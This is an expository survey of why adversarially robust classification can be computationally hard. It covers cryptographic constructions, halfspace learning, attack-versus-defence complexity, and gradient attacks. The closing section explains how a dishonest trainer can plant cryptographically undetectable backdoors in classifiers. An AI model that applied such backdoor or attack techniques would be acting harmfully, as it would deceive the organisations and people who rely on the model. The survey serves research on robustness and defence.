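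An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a decoder can recover it after some bits have changed. The simplest code repeats every bit five times and decodes by majority vote, but an attacker can defeat it by changing three copies of the same bit. Better codes spread each message bit over the whole encoded string. Some efficient codes encode an n-bit message in a string whose length m is proportional to n, and can recover the message after any m/8 bits change.

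Degwekar and colleagues also replaced the generator with a pseudorandom function. A pseudorandom function F_k is fast to compute with its short secret key k, but no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish it from a table of random bits. Pseudorandom functions exist if any one-way function does, so the task no longer depends on factoring.

The construction makes each example from a random string x. For class 0, it encodes the pair (x, F_k(x)). For class 1, it flips the function's bit and encodes (x, 1 − F_k(x)). It then puts the label in front of the encoding, so ordinary classification only requires reading the first bit.

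- **With the key**, a classifier ignores the first bit, decodes the rest, computes F_k(x) and checks whether the bit in the pair matches. For an encoded string of 8,000 bits, this works after any 1,000 changes.
- **Without the key**, a learner fails after one change. The attacker sets the first bit to 0, and the learner then has to predict F_k(x) for an x it has almost certainly never seen. If x has 100 bits, a million examples cover about one possible x in 10²⁴.

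More examples would not solve the problem. By the earlier counting argument, a moderate number provides enough information to identify a robust classifier among the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates that a 1,000-bit key allows, but the computation needed to find it is difficult. Degwekar and colleagues also describe how better codes could raise the tolerated share of changes from an eighth to nearly a quarter, or to nearly a half with a more elaborate construction.

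One weakness of this example is that a learner can label unaltered strings but cannot produce new valid ones, because that would require computing F_k(x) for a new x. Robust learning might therefore be hard only because the original data are hard to learn to generate.

### A version from noisy parity

Degwekar and colleagues ruled out that explanation with a task based on learning parity with noise, which is the earlier secret-subset problem with some of the labels wrong. Class 0 is a linear code, a set of strings in which adding any two bit by bit (with 1 + 1 = 0) gives another string in the set. Class 1 contains the same strings with every bit flipped.

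Without an attacker, this task is very easy, because Gaussian elimination recovers the whole code from a moderate number of examples. New examples are just as easy to make, since the sum of two class 0 strings is in class 0 and the sum of three class 1 strings is in class 1.

The attacker flips a few randomly chosen bits. Under the parity assumption, a noisy string from the code looks random to any efficient algorithm. A random string with all its bits flipped is still random, so no efficient learner can tell noisy strings from the two classes apart, even with a full description of the code. The best known algorithms for the general noisy parity problem take time close to exponential in the size of the problem.

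An efficient robust classifier nevertheless exists, because whoever designs the code can hide a trapdoor in it. The trapdoor is a list of n checks, each covering t positions, where t is a small odd number. In every class 0 string, the bits at those positions add up to an even number. Class 1 strings have all their bits flipped, which makes the sum odd because t is odd, so every check fails. Each position appears in at most t checks, so changing one bit can change the result of at most t of them.

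With n = 360,000, the construction uses strings of 2.88 million bits and t = 199. An attacker who changes 600 bits can spoil at most 600 · 199 = 119,400 checks, fewer than a third of the total, so a majority vote among the checks still gives the right class. In general, the classifier tolerates changes to about √m bits in a string of length m. This is a much smaller share of the string than the code-based task allows, and the construction requires a more specific assumption than one-way functions. But it shows that robust learning can be hard even when a learner can fully model and reproduce the unaltered data.

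Degwekar and colleagues give a similar construction from learning with errors, where the coordinates are whole numbers modulo a large q and the noise adds small amounts to them instead of flipping bits. They measure the attack in the ℓ∞ norm, the usual norm for attacks on images.

### Tasks with no efficient robust classifier

In all these tasks, anyone who has the secret can classify quickly. Nakkiran had already removed the secret in January 2019 by replacing the pseudorandom function with a function g that no efficient program can compute noticeably better than by guessing. Degwekar and colleagues combined this idea with error-correcting codes. A classifier with unlimited time can decode the string and compute g, so it tolerates changes to an eighth of the bits. But once the attacker erases the label, no efficient classifier does better than chance.

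This result needs no cryptographic assumption, because almost any random table can serve as g. For 100-bit inputs, the table has about 10³⁰ entries. Possible tables so outnumber short programs that, for almost every table, no program shorter than 10²⁶ bits gets even 51% of the entries right.

But nobody could generate the data efficiently either, since each example contains a value of g. One-way functions solve this problem. Given a one-way function f that maps n-bit strings one-to-one onto n-bit strings, anyone can pick x, compute f(x), and attach one bit of information about x that is hard to guess from f(x) alone. Making the example is easy because x is chosen first, while a robust classifier has to recover the bit from f(x).

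Another example uses noisy parity with a suitable random code. It makes the stronger assumption that even unlimited time spent studying the code in advance would not help. Under that assumption, no efficient classifier is robust to an attacker who flips a tenth of the bits. Efficient robust classification can therefore be possible at a small perturbation radius and impossible at a larger one.

Nakkiran also built a version of these tasks in which every coordinate, taken alone, is uniformly distributed. This addresses the possible objection that the label-revealing coordinate makes the tasks artificial. In this version, small differences between pairs of coordinates reveal the label. A simple classifier that uses these differences stays accurate under random noise but fails under chosen perturbations, as image classifiers do.

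Uncertainty about the attack can have a similar effect. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) constructs a task that a small classifier can solve robustly if the perturbation metric is known during training, but that no small classifier can solve robustly if the attacker's metric is chosen afterwards.

### The universal adversary

A universal adversary is a single efficient procedure for perturbing inputs that defeats every efficiently learned classifier for a task. Degwekar and colleagues require that no such classifier label the perturbed inputs correctly with probability noticeably above 1/2.

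Saying that a universal adversary exists is much stronger than saying that every learned classifier has adversarial examples. Those examples might be too hard for any real attacker to find, and each classifier might need a different attack. A universal adversary is efficient by definition and doesn't depend on the classifier. In the code-based task it sets one bit to 0, and in the parity task it flips random bits. Keeping the classifier secret, or retraining it after seeing the attack, therefore gives no protection.

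An intermediate case is an attacker who has to query each classifier to find its mistakes. Degwekar and colleagues note that such an attacker can be turned into a universal one against all classifiers that run within a fixed time limit, but its running time then grows with that limit. The full definition requires a single attacker that works against classifiers of every polynomial running time. This requirement makes the hardness results stronger, but it also means that the converse theorem, which derives cryptography from hard robust learning, applies to fewer cases.

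Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, studied a related attack in which the attacker's inputs must be indistinguishable from ordinary data, so that a defender cannot reject them. The attack has no perturbation radius. Using fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, they built a task where such inputs fool every defender with limited resources, even though the attacker uses fewer resources than the defender.

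### The constructions compared

In the table, m is the length of the encoded string or list of numbers, and d is the dimension of the hidden-direction task. "Unlimited" means the classifier with the stated radius is not efficient.

| Task | Assumption | Tolerated radius | What stays easy | What becomes hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden directions | None, but covers only statistical query algorithms | About (log d)^0.49 in ℓ2, for inputs of norm about √d | Learning an ordinary classifier | Learning a robust classifier |
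| Blum-Blum-Shub | Quadratic residuosity | A constant number of bits; a constant share if unlimited | Learning an ordinary classifier | Learning a robust classifier |
| Pseudorandom function with code | One-way functions | m/8 bits | Learning an ordinary classifier | Learning a robust classifier |
| Parity, low noise | Learning parity with noise | About √m bits | Learning an ordinary classifier and generating new examples | Learning a robust classifier |
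| Learning with errors | Learning with errors | About q/m in ℓ∞, for numbers modulo q | Learning an ordinary classifier and generating new examples | Learning a robust classifier |
| Hard function with code | None | m/8 bits (unlimited) | Computing an ordinary classifier | Computing any robust classifier |
| One-way permutation with code | One-way permutations | m/8 bits (unlimited) | Computing an ordinary classifier and sampling the data | Computing any robust classifier |
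| Parity, high noise | Parity with noise stays hard after preprocessing | About m/10 bits (unlimited) | Learning an ordinary classifier and generating new examples | Computing any robust classifier |

The results depend heavily on how the data are distributed. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) gives an algorithm for Gaussian inputs that learns a robust classifier almost as accurate as the best one with a limited boundary, meaning that for every distance r, at most a fraction K·r of inputs lie within r of the boundary between the classes. For fixed K and accuracy, the running time is polynomial in the dimension. But it grows quickly with K, and the algorithm is not efficient for arbitrary convex regions in high dimensions.

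Lange and colleagues show that without the Gaussian assumption, the same goal can require exponentially many examples. In their counterexample, the data lie on the widely separated strings of an error-correcting code, so any assignment of labels is robust. The data in the code-based task of Degwekar and colleagues are arranged the same way, but a short key determines the labels, so the task requires only a moderate number of examples and the remaining obstacle is computation.

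## Are real classification tasks hard in this way?

Researchers designed all of the tasks above to be hard. We can judge natural tasks, such as classifying photographs, indirectly by asking what would follow if one of them were hard in the same way. Degwekar and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, such a task would yield working cryptography.

### From hard learning to one-way functions

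Under the theorem, one-way functions exist if two conditions hold. First, some robust classifier labels at least 90% of inputs correctly under every change within the perturbation radius. Second, a universal adversary limits every efficiently learned classifier to at most 60% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

The proof applies the adversary to every input of both classes. The robust classifier outputs "class 1" for at least 90% of the perturbed class 1 inputs and at most 10% of the perturbed class 0 inputs, a gap of 80 percentage points. An efficient learner's gap is at most 20 points, since a larger one would give it more than 60% accuracy. The perturbed classes are therefore very different, but no efficient algorithm can distinguish them well. By a standard result, any such pair yields a one-way function if an efficient program can generate the data.

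In outline, the function takes all the random choices that determine the task, a labelled training set, and one more perturbed example. It outputs the training set and the perturbed example without its label. Anyone who could efficiently recover a typical set of choices that match the output could read off the missing label, because the training set nearly determines the task and the perturbed classes hardly overlap. This would give them an efficient robust learner, which the second premise rules out.

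Under further conditions, the task also gives weak public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can read it. To send the bit 1, the sender generates a fresh class 1 input and runs the adversary on it. The receiver then recovers the class using the robust classifier, which is the secret key. With the theorem's constants, the receiver may misread one bit in ten, and an eavesdropper may guess six in ten correctly.

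This scheme requires that anyone can generate new unaltered inputs and that someone can create the task together with its robust classifier. The low-noise parity task meets both conditions. The code-based task fails the first because generating new valid strings requires the key. Classifying photographs fails the second because nobody produces photographs along with a secret classifier.

Degwekar and colleagues would be very surprised if classifying photographs gave rise to public-key encryption, or even to one-way functions. They therefore suggest, optimistically, that when a natural task has a robust classifier, there is also an efficient way to find it that researchers have not yet discovered.

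This is a judgement about photographs, and the theorem doesn't establish it. Most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist, so getting one from photographs wouldn't contradict that belief. The judgement is more persuasive for public-key encryption, which we know how to build only from a few highly structured problems. But the theorem gives public-key encryption only under conditions that photographs don't meet.

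### Failures that the theorem does not cover

Real attacks on image classifiers rarely resemble a universal adversary, because the attacker usually computes the perturbation from the gradient of one particular network. Degwekar and colleagues know of no way to derive one-way functions from hardness against an attacker who has to query each classifier. Robust learning from photographs could therefore be intractable against tailored attacks even if the images can't be used to build one-way functions.

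The theorem also assumes that learned classifiers do little better than guessing. The best CIFAR-10 network keeps about 75% accuracy under the strongest known attacks, while guessing among the ten classes gives 10%. If computational hardness prevents further progress, it is only partial, and the theorem doesn't apply.

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general gap. The proof takes any class of functions that no efficient algorithm can learn, repeats each input bit 2k + 1 times, and appends the label as one extra bit. An adversary who can flip k bits can corrupt the label bit but can't change the majority value of any repeated bit, so a robust learner has to solve the original hard problem.

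This construction needs only a hard learning problem. One-way functions guarantee that such problems exist, but Gourdeau and colleagues note that researchers believe hard learning problems alone are not enough to build one-way functions. This is compatible with the theorem of Degwekar and colleagues, which requires a stronger kind of hardness. A class is hard to learn if every efficient learner fails on some function and some distribution, which may differ from learner to learner. The theorem requires an efficient program that generates tasks on which all efficient learners fail. Robust learning could therefore be hard even if cryptography is impossible, although these tasks are as contrived as the earlier ones.

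### Simple rules that are hard to learn robustly

Hardness results for simpler classes do not rely on the hidden label, but they have other limits. A monotone conjunction assigns the label 1 to a bit string if the bits at certain positions are all 1, and 0 otherwise. This class is easy to learn in the ordinary sense. Gourdeau and colleagues studied it under a different definition of robustness, which requires the classifier to agree with the true rule at every altered string, even where the alteration changes the true label.

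For uniformly random strings of n bits, an efficient algorithm can learn the rule robustly if the attacker flips at most on the order of log n bits. If the number of flips grows faster than log n, no polynomial number of examples is enough.

Suppose the rule labels a string 1 only if 40 particular positions all contain 1. A random string satisfies it with a probability of about one in 10¹², so a million random examples will almost certainly all have the label 0. A rule that used 40 entirely different positions would almost certainly give them the same labels. At least half of all strings have 20 or more ones among those other positions, so an attacker can set all 40 to 1 by flipping at most 20 bits. The two rules then almost always disagree about the altered string, and the learner cannot tell which is correct.

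More computation would not help, because the examples don't contain enough information to identify the rule. A learner that can ask for the labels of n strings of its choice can identify the rule exactly. This result supports the data-shortage explanation, not the computational one. It doesn't conflict with the proofs that robust learning needs only moderate amounts of data, because those proofs require the classifier to keep the original label.

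Without assumptions about the distribution, flipping a single bit can make learners fail for almost every concept class. If the first two bits always agree in the data, a learner cannot tell from any number of examples which one determines the label, and flipping one makes the two candidate rules disagree.

### Halfspaces

A halfspace classifier labels an input by which side of a flat boundary it lies on. It labels an input correctly under every change of size γ exactly when the input lies on the correct side, more than γ from the boundary. Learning a robust halfspace is therefore the same as learning one with a margin of γ, a problem researchers had already studied extensively.

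In *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (2020), Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi call the earlier hard tasks artificial because those tasks don't correspond to natural classes of functions. They list polynomial-time algorithms for learning robust halfspaces when the labels are clean or contain only random errors. They also cite a 2019 proof by Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan that robust learning is hard for quadratic boundaries, even with clean labels.

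Classifiers with quadratic boundaries are the best example so far of a natural class that is hard to learn robustly. They are easy to learn in the ordinary sense, because a quadratic boundary becomes flat once the learner adds every product of two coordinates as a new coordinate. However, the hardness proof covers only proper learners, which must output a classifier from the class they are learning, and a neural network trained on photographs doesn't have this restriction.

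Even halfspaces are difficult to learn robustly when the labels contain arbitrary errors. Finding the best robust halfspace exactly is intractable, so Diakonikolas and colleagues look for one that is robust to perturbations of up to 90% of the radius and has at most 1.1 times the best possible error.

Their algorithm uses a simple learner that updates after each mistake and, on clean data, makes at most M mistakes, where M is of order 1/γ². The algorithm repeatedly gives this learner a random example that the current halfspace gets wrong. A falsely labelled example can cause a wrong update, so a run is sure to succeed only if all of these examples are clean. For M = 10, the proof guarantees each run only about a 2 in 10¹⁸ chance of success, so the algorithm has to start over many times.

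For inputs of Euclidean norm at most 1 and a radius of 0.1, the number of runs is about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, ignoring constants. In the ℓ∞ norm, the dimension d replaces 2 as the base, so a CIFAR-10 image, which contains 3,072 numbers, would require about 10³⁴⁹ runs. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that no proper learner can do much better in the ℓ∞ norm, assuming that even approximate solutions to 3SAT, a standard logic problem, take exponential time. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019) leaves open how fast a learner could be if it could output another kind of classifier.

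### Why ordinary polynomial regression is fragile

Learners that can output other kinds of classifier do better when the inputs follow a known distribution. The main results measure robustness by boundary volume, the probability that a random input lies within distance r of some point that the classifier labels differently. A classifier's robust error is at most its ordinary error plus its boundary volume.

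For Gaussian inputs, a halfspace has a boundary volume of at most about 0.8·r, or 4% for r = 0.05. But the fastest known learner for halfspaces with arbitrary label errors fits a polynomial to the labels and classifies by whether its value exceeds a threshold, rather than outputting a halfspace. Lange and Vasilyan (2025) point out in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* that such a classifier can be accurate but fragile.

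Their example of a fragile classifier is the sign of a product of many coordinates, which flips whenever any one of them crosses zero. With 100 coordinates, about 55% of inputs have at least one coordinate within 0.01 of zero and are therefore vulnerable at a radius of 0.01, compared with 0.8% for a halfspace.

Lange and Vasilyan fix this by requiring that random noise rarely change the polynomial's classification. A final step tests random perturbations of each input and changes the input's label if too many of them get a different one. This removes small regions with the wrong label that an attacker could reach. Getting within ε of the best halfspace's error takes time of about d^(1/ε²), the same as without robustness apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent.

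The correction step fails for more complicated shapes. For example, if the true class is a band between two parallel planes, much narrower than the perturbation radius, every point inside it looks like an island, so the correction removes the whole band.

### Learning robust classifiers from Gaussian data

In November 2026, Lange and colleagues published an algorithm for Gaussian inputs that extends the result for halfspaces to all functions whose boundary volume is at most K·r at every radius r. The algorithm finds a classifier whose ordinary error is within ε of the best such function's error and whose boundary volume is at most a constant times K·r.

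A natural approach is to look for a polynomial that fits the labels and varies little within distance r of a typical input, but finding the highest and lowest values of a polynomial in a ball is NP-hard. A bound on the polynomial's Lipschitz constant is easier to impose, but would rule out accurate solutions, because an accurate polynomial has to change sharply where the label changes.

Lange and colleagues instead add an auxiliary coordinate, a, and fit a polynomial Q(x, a). Its value at a = 0 is the prediction for x. Its values at a = r and a = −r should be upper and lower bounds on the predictions for all points within distance r of x. The training data contain labels but no distances to the boundary, so these bounds have to come from a self-consistency condition:

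‖∇ₓQ(x, a)‖ ≤ ∂Q(x, a)/∂a.

The left side is the fastest rate at which Q can change as the input moves, and the right side is the rate at which Q rises with a. Along a straight line from (x, r) to (y, 0), where y is within distance r of x, moving the input can raise Q, but lowering a reduces it by at least as much. The prediction at y therefore cannot exceed Q(x, r). By the same argument from (x, −r), it cannot be lower than Q(x, −r). For example, in one dimension Q(x, a) = x + a satisfies the condition with equality and gives the correct range, from x − r to x + r.

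The algorithm then turns predictions into labels by choosing a threshold between 0 and 1. If the bounds for an input are 0.7 and 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, no change within the radius can alter its label. The probability that a random threshold falls between the bounds equals the distance between them, so keeping that distance small on average limits the boundary volume.

The requirements on Q are convex, so standard methods can find the best polynomial without getting stuck in poor solutions. The actual algorithm allows tiny violations of the self-consistency condition, then smooths the polynomial to limit their effect. It also combines three thresholds by dividing the input space into parallel strips, because a single threshold might give a low error or a small boundary volume but not both. Lange and colleagues credit OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with proposing the auxiliary coordinate.

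### How long the algorithm would take

Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent, the running time is

d^(K²/ε² + K⁴r²/ε⁴).

Ordinary polynomial regression takes about d^(K²/ε²) steps, so the second term is the extra computation needed for robustness. The table gives rough step counts for K = 1 and inputs of 3,072 numbers, the size of a CIFAR-10 image.

| Extra error ε | Radius r | Exponent without robustness | Exponent with robustness | Steps with robustness |
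|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 25 | about 25 | about 10⁸⁷ |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 | 101 | about 10³⁵² |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 | 200 | about 10⁶⁹⁷ |

The time is polynomial because the exponent doesn't depend on d. But with an exponent of 200, doubling the dimension multiplies the time by about 10⁶⁰, so the algorithm is efficient only in theory. The exponent can be even larger for more complex shapes. K can grow in proportion to m for a class defined by m halfspaces, and for arbitrary convex regions it can be of order d^(1/4), which makes the exponent grow with the dimension.

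Most of this running time is needed even without robustness. Lange and colleagues cite a lower bound showing that statistical query algorithms need about d^(K²/ε²) time to learn an ordinary classifier for this broad class. When K·r is no larger than about ε, adding robustness leaves the exponent the same up to logarithmic factors. So in this setting robust learning is not much harder than ordinary learning, but both are far too slow to be practical.

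### Why the hidden-direction task remains hard

The algorithm does not contradict the theorem of Bubeck and colleagues about the hidden-direction task, because the inputs in that task, unlike the algorithm's, are not Gaussian along the hidden directions. Almost no coordinates along those directions fall in the gaps between the two classes' values.

Gaussian inputs would fill those gaps, and many would lie close to the classifier's boundary. With a single hidden direction, the classes alternate at intervals of about 1/√m, where m is the number of matched moments, so K would be at least of order √m. In the theorem, m is a power of d, so a running time of d^(K²/ε²) would be exponential in a power of d, which is consistent with the lower bound.

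Photographs aren't Gaussian either. Lange and colleagues extend their result to strongly log-concave distributions, which have a single peak and tails at least as thin as a Gaussian's. The extension depends on another mathematical result that has been announced without a published proof, and even if that result holds, the extension wouldn't cover data that form separate clusters.

*Testable Sanitization via Boundary Geometry* (Zampetakis, Mamali and colleagues, 2026) avoids assumptions about the distribution by starting from an existing classifier. According to Lange and colleagues, the algorithm receives samples of the data and a classifier that supposedly has a small boundary volume. It must either reject the classifier or return a similar one whose boundary volume is certain to be small, and it may not reject a classifier whose boundary volume is in fact small.

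The repaired classifier is robust only within a radius about √d times smaller than the promised one, and no method can avoid this loss in general, up to logarithmic factors. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, so a promised radius of 1 shrinks to about 0.02. The method also leaves the original learning problem unsolved, because someone must first find a classifier that is robust at the larger radius.

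### What human vision shows

Human vision is incomplete evidence that a robust classifier for photographs exists. Bubeck and colleagues note that human error is low but not zero, and that some altered images also mislead people. Attackers can compute the gradient of a neural network but not of a human brain, so nobody has tested people against perturbations optimized for them in the same way. Human robust accuracy may therefore be lower than it appears.

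Even if human vision is fully robust, a robust classifier may still be hard to learn. In the cryptographic tasks, anyone with the key can classify robustly and quickly, but that doesn't help a learner find the key.

Evolution and childhood experience produced a robust classifier in human vision without unlimited computation, which is some evidence against hardness of the cryptographic kind. But evolution had hundreds of millions of years, and children learn by moving around and handling objects as well as by looking. Human vision therefore doesn't show that a computer could find a robust classifier from labelled photographs in a feasible amount of time.

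The labels on photographs are also human judgements, so people supplied the labelling rule and didn't have to discover someone else's. They are closer to a cryptographer who chooses a key and then generates data from it, while a machine has to recover the rule from the examples.

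## Is attacking a classifier easier than defending it?

In the constructed tasks, almost all the computational difficulty falls on the defender. The defender faces an intractable learning problem, while the attacker can usually succeed just by erasing the coordinate that reveals the label. Bubeck and colleagues remarked in 2018 that attackers seemed to be winning the arms race with defenders.

Photographs have no known coordinate of this kind, so an attacker has to search for a change that causes a misclassification. That search can also be intractable, so it is less obvious that attacking is easier than defending.

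### Finding an attack and ruling out every attack

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, compared the difficulty of attacking and defending ReLU networks, which use only sums, multiplication by constants and the function ReLU(t) = max(t, 0). For the attacker, deciding whether some input within the perturbation radius gets a different label from the original is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed adversarial example quickly by running the network on it, but a method that efficiently found one whenever one existed could also be used to efficiently solve every other problem whose answers are quick to check.

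The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into an attack on a network. 3SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 when this condition fails and 0 when it holds, so a network can count the failed conditions and classify an input by whether any fail. Suppose the network first rounds every coordinate to 0 or 1, and the attacker starts with every coordinate at ½ and may change each by up to ½. The attacker can then reach every combination of values, about 10³⁰ of them with 100 variables. If the starting point fails some condition, an adversarial example exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

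The defender has to decide whether some setting of the parameters makes the network robust. Marro and Lombardi proved that this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, even if the network has to be robust around only one input. The hierarchy sorts problems by how often "there exists" and "for all" alternate in their statement. The attacker's problem, whether there exists an input that fools a given model, is in NP, the first level. The defender's problem is on the second level because it adds a "for all": whether there exists a model that gives the right answer for all permitted changes to the input.

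The extra difficulty of defending lies in checking an answer. Running the network once confirms that an attack succeeds, but confirming that a network is robust requires ruling out every attack. If the levels of the polynomial hierarchy differ, as complexity theorists strongly conjecture, robust training is intractable in the worst case even with a machine that solves every attack problem instantly.

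Marro and Lombardi built the hard networks for the proof and did not examine how likely such networks are to arise in practice. Each instance also specifies which parameter settings are allowed. Without such a restriction, setting every weight to zero would give a constant classifier, which is robust but useless. The theorem is narrower than the cryptographic results in one respect, because it concerns finding parameters for a given network, while those results rule out even a learner that may output any efficient program.

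Marro and Lombardi give two pieces of evidence that the gap matters in practice. Later attacks broke many published defences, and in logic puzzles, second-level problems are much harder to solve than ordinary 3SAT. But Marro and Lombardi also list advantages for the attacker that are unrelated to the hierarchy. An attacker can query the target before acting and needs to succeed on only one input at a time, while a defender has to protect a large range of inputs without losing much accuracy. These advantages alone could explain why so many defences were broken.

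### A defence that checks each input

A defender can reverse the asymmetry by doing the hard computation when each input arrives. Marro and Lombardi's method, Counter-Attack, runs an attack on every input. If the attack finds an input within radius ε that the classifier labels differently, the method flags the original, and a slower but more reliable judge, such as a person, can take over. Otherwise the method returns the classifier's answer.

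This works because distance is symmetric. Suppose a classifier labels negative numbers "panda" and positive numbers "gibbon", and ε is 1. An attacker moves a panda from −0.4 to 0.3. The check finds negative numbers within a distance of 1, including the original −0.4, and flags the input. To get an unflagged "gibbon", the attacker has to move the input past 1, a change of more than 1.4.

In general, an attacker whose radius is larger than ε has to find a misclassified input that has no differently labelled input within ε. Marro and Lombardi proved that this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, while running the defence is only NP-hard. By contrast, attacking a classifier that runs in polynomial time is a problem in NP, because running the classifier is enough to check a proposed adversarial example.

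The protection takes a lot of computation and can flag inputs that nobody has altered. The check would flag the unaltered panda at −0.4, and it flags every input if the underlying classifier is fragile around all of them. Marro and Lombardi also expect attacks to be easy in practice when the attacker's radius is much larger than ε.

Another result suggests that the advantage depends on the task. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) proves that every learnable classification task has either an attack that fools every defender up to about the square root of the attack's size, or a defence that withstands every attacker up to about the square root of the defence's size. In the first case, an attack of size 10¹² would fool every defender of size up to about 10⁶. The theorem does not establish which case applies to photographs.

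### How close practical attacks come to the minimum

Marro and Lombardi also measured how much NP-hardness hinders attackers in practice. They took about 2,300 test images each from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and trained nine small networks for each collection. For every image, they ran six standard attacks plus random noise and kept the nearest adversarial example found. They then used an exact solver to compute the true minimum distance.

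On MNIST, the closest adversarial example the attacks found was on average 4.09% farther from the input than the nearest one that exists. On CIFAR-10, it was 2.21% farther. With faster settings, the averages were 4.65% and 2.04%, and the attacks took about eight hours on one desktop computer. The main experiment, including the exact solver, used about 45,000 processor-core hours on a cluster.

These networks had only about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, because exact solving quickly becomes too slow as networks grow. Marro and Lombardi also left out the images for which the solver could not establish the minimum, about 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10. Attacks may do worse on those images. Even so, the attacks came close to the optimum on most images.

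Easy attacks are compatible with NP-hardness, which only means that, if P ≠ NP, no efficient method works for every network and every input. An attacker faces networks that people actually train, can choose among many inputs, and needs just one adversarial example within the radius, which is easier than finding the nearest one.

### Why a single gradient step can be enough

For some networks, there is a proof that attacks are easy. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied networks of the form

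f(x) = (a₁·ψ(w₁·x) + … + a_k·ψ(w_k·x)) / √k.

Here x is an input of d numbers with Euclidean norm √d, and the sign of f(x) gives its class. Each of the k hidden units has a random weight vector w of length about 1 and a random sign a, and ψ is a fixed function such as ReLU.

For ReLU, the size of the output f(x) and the length of its gradient are both typically about 0.7. If the gradient stays nearly constant along the way, a step of length s along the gradient, in the direction that moves the output toward zero, changes the output by about 0.7·s. A typical output therefore reaches zero after a step of length about 1. For a photograph represented by 150,000 numbers, that is about 0.3% of the input's norm.

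Most of the proof shows that the gradient stays nearly constant. A step of length 1 changes the value w·x in a typical hidden unit by only about 1/√d, or 0.003, so very few units switch on or off. The network is therefore almost linear over the distance an attacker needs, although it is complicated over distances comparable to √d. This supports the explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues that many tiny changes add up in a nearly linear function.

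The theorem covers smooth functions ψ for any width k from a moderate constant up to nearly exponential in d. For ReLU, the width has to be somewhat larger than d and must grow more slowly than an exponential of √d. An earlier proof by Amit Daniely and Hadas Schacham covered ReLU networks with far fewer than d units, for an attack that takes several gradient steps. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the attack to more general functions ψ. In experiments by Bubeck and colleagues, one gradient step changed the class of every tested input once d and k exceeded 50. The same happened in networks with up to six hidden layers, although these networks had to be larger.

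The theorem applies to networks with random weights, as they are before training, so it does not explain why trained networks are vulnerable. Adversarial training can make networks fairly resistant to one-step attacks, although attacks with several steps still succeed.

### Training that leads to fragile networks

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved a result about trained networks in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022). Their simplest example has as many training inputs as dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions, input i has the value 100 in coordinate i and 0 everywhere else. Half of the inputs are labelled positive and half negative. Two networks with one hidden unit per training input both classify all the inputs correctly. In the table, tᵢ is the value of coordinate i. Unit i adds its output to the score if training input i is labelled positive and subtracts it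 if the label is negative.

| | Robust network | Fragile network |
|---|---|---|
| Output of unit i | ReLU(0.02·tᵢ − 1) | ReLU(0.01·tᵢ) |
| Score on the training inputs | +1 or −1 | +1 or −1 |
| Sum of squared parameters | 20,004 | 10,001 |
| Perturbation needed to change the class | At least 50 | At most 2.83 |

In the fragile network, each unit is exactly at its threshold for every input except its own. An attacker can take a positive input and add 0.04 to each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to negative inputs, a change of Euclidean length 2.83. The units for those negative inputs then subtract 0.0004 each, or 2 in total, and the score falls from 1 to −1. In the robust network, the same change leaves those units far below their thresholds, so they subtract nothing.

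Gradient training tends towards fragile networks because their parameters are smaller. Vardi and colleagues analysed gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, using a standard loss. Earlier work had shown that once this training classifies every example correctly, the proportions among the parameters converge to those of a stationary point of the problem of minimising the sum of squared parameters while keeping every score at least 1 on the correct side. A network can therefore have a large margin relative to its parameters and still have adversarial examples close to its inputs.

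Vardi and colleagues proved that, in two-layer ReLU networks of any width, every such stationary point is fragile if the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other and there are not too many of them. If the inputs are almost exactly perpendicular and their number is close to the theorem's limit, a perturbation of constant length is enough to change the classification, while a robust network could tolerate one of order √d. For random inputs, the theorem covers only about √d examples, and the perturbation has length about d^(1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. When d is 10,000, the perturbation has length about 10, while √d is 100.

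The sum of the positive inputs minus the sum of the negative ones gives a perturbation direction that works for every training input. An attacker who has the training data can compute it without seeing the network. In experiments with up to 1,000 dimensions and far more examples than the theorem allows, one perturbation along this direction still changed the class of at least 92% of the training inputs, though it was much shorter than √d.

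These experiments used random points with random labels, and the theorem concerns training inputs, not new ones. Still, the robust network in the example is simple to write down from the data, so computational hardness cannot be why gradient training fails to find it. The failure comes from the training method, as the missing-algorithm explanation would predict.

### Weaknesses planted by the trainer

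So far the trainer and the defender have been the same party. Many organizations pay someone else to train their models, and a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness that only someone with a secret key can exploit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that buys a classifier for loan applications. With a backdoor, the trainer could secretly charge applicants to learn which small changes to their details would guarantee approval.

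Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect some backdoors. Their first construction works for any classifier and needs only one-way functions, but it hides the backdoor only from a user who can query the model without examining its code. Their second construction hides the backdoor even from a user who has all the parameters and the training data. The trainer follows the agreed procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. They proved this second result only for certain simple networks with one hidden layer, and they left open whether such a backdoor can survive further training.

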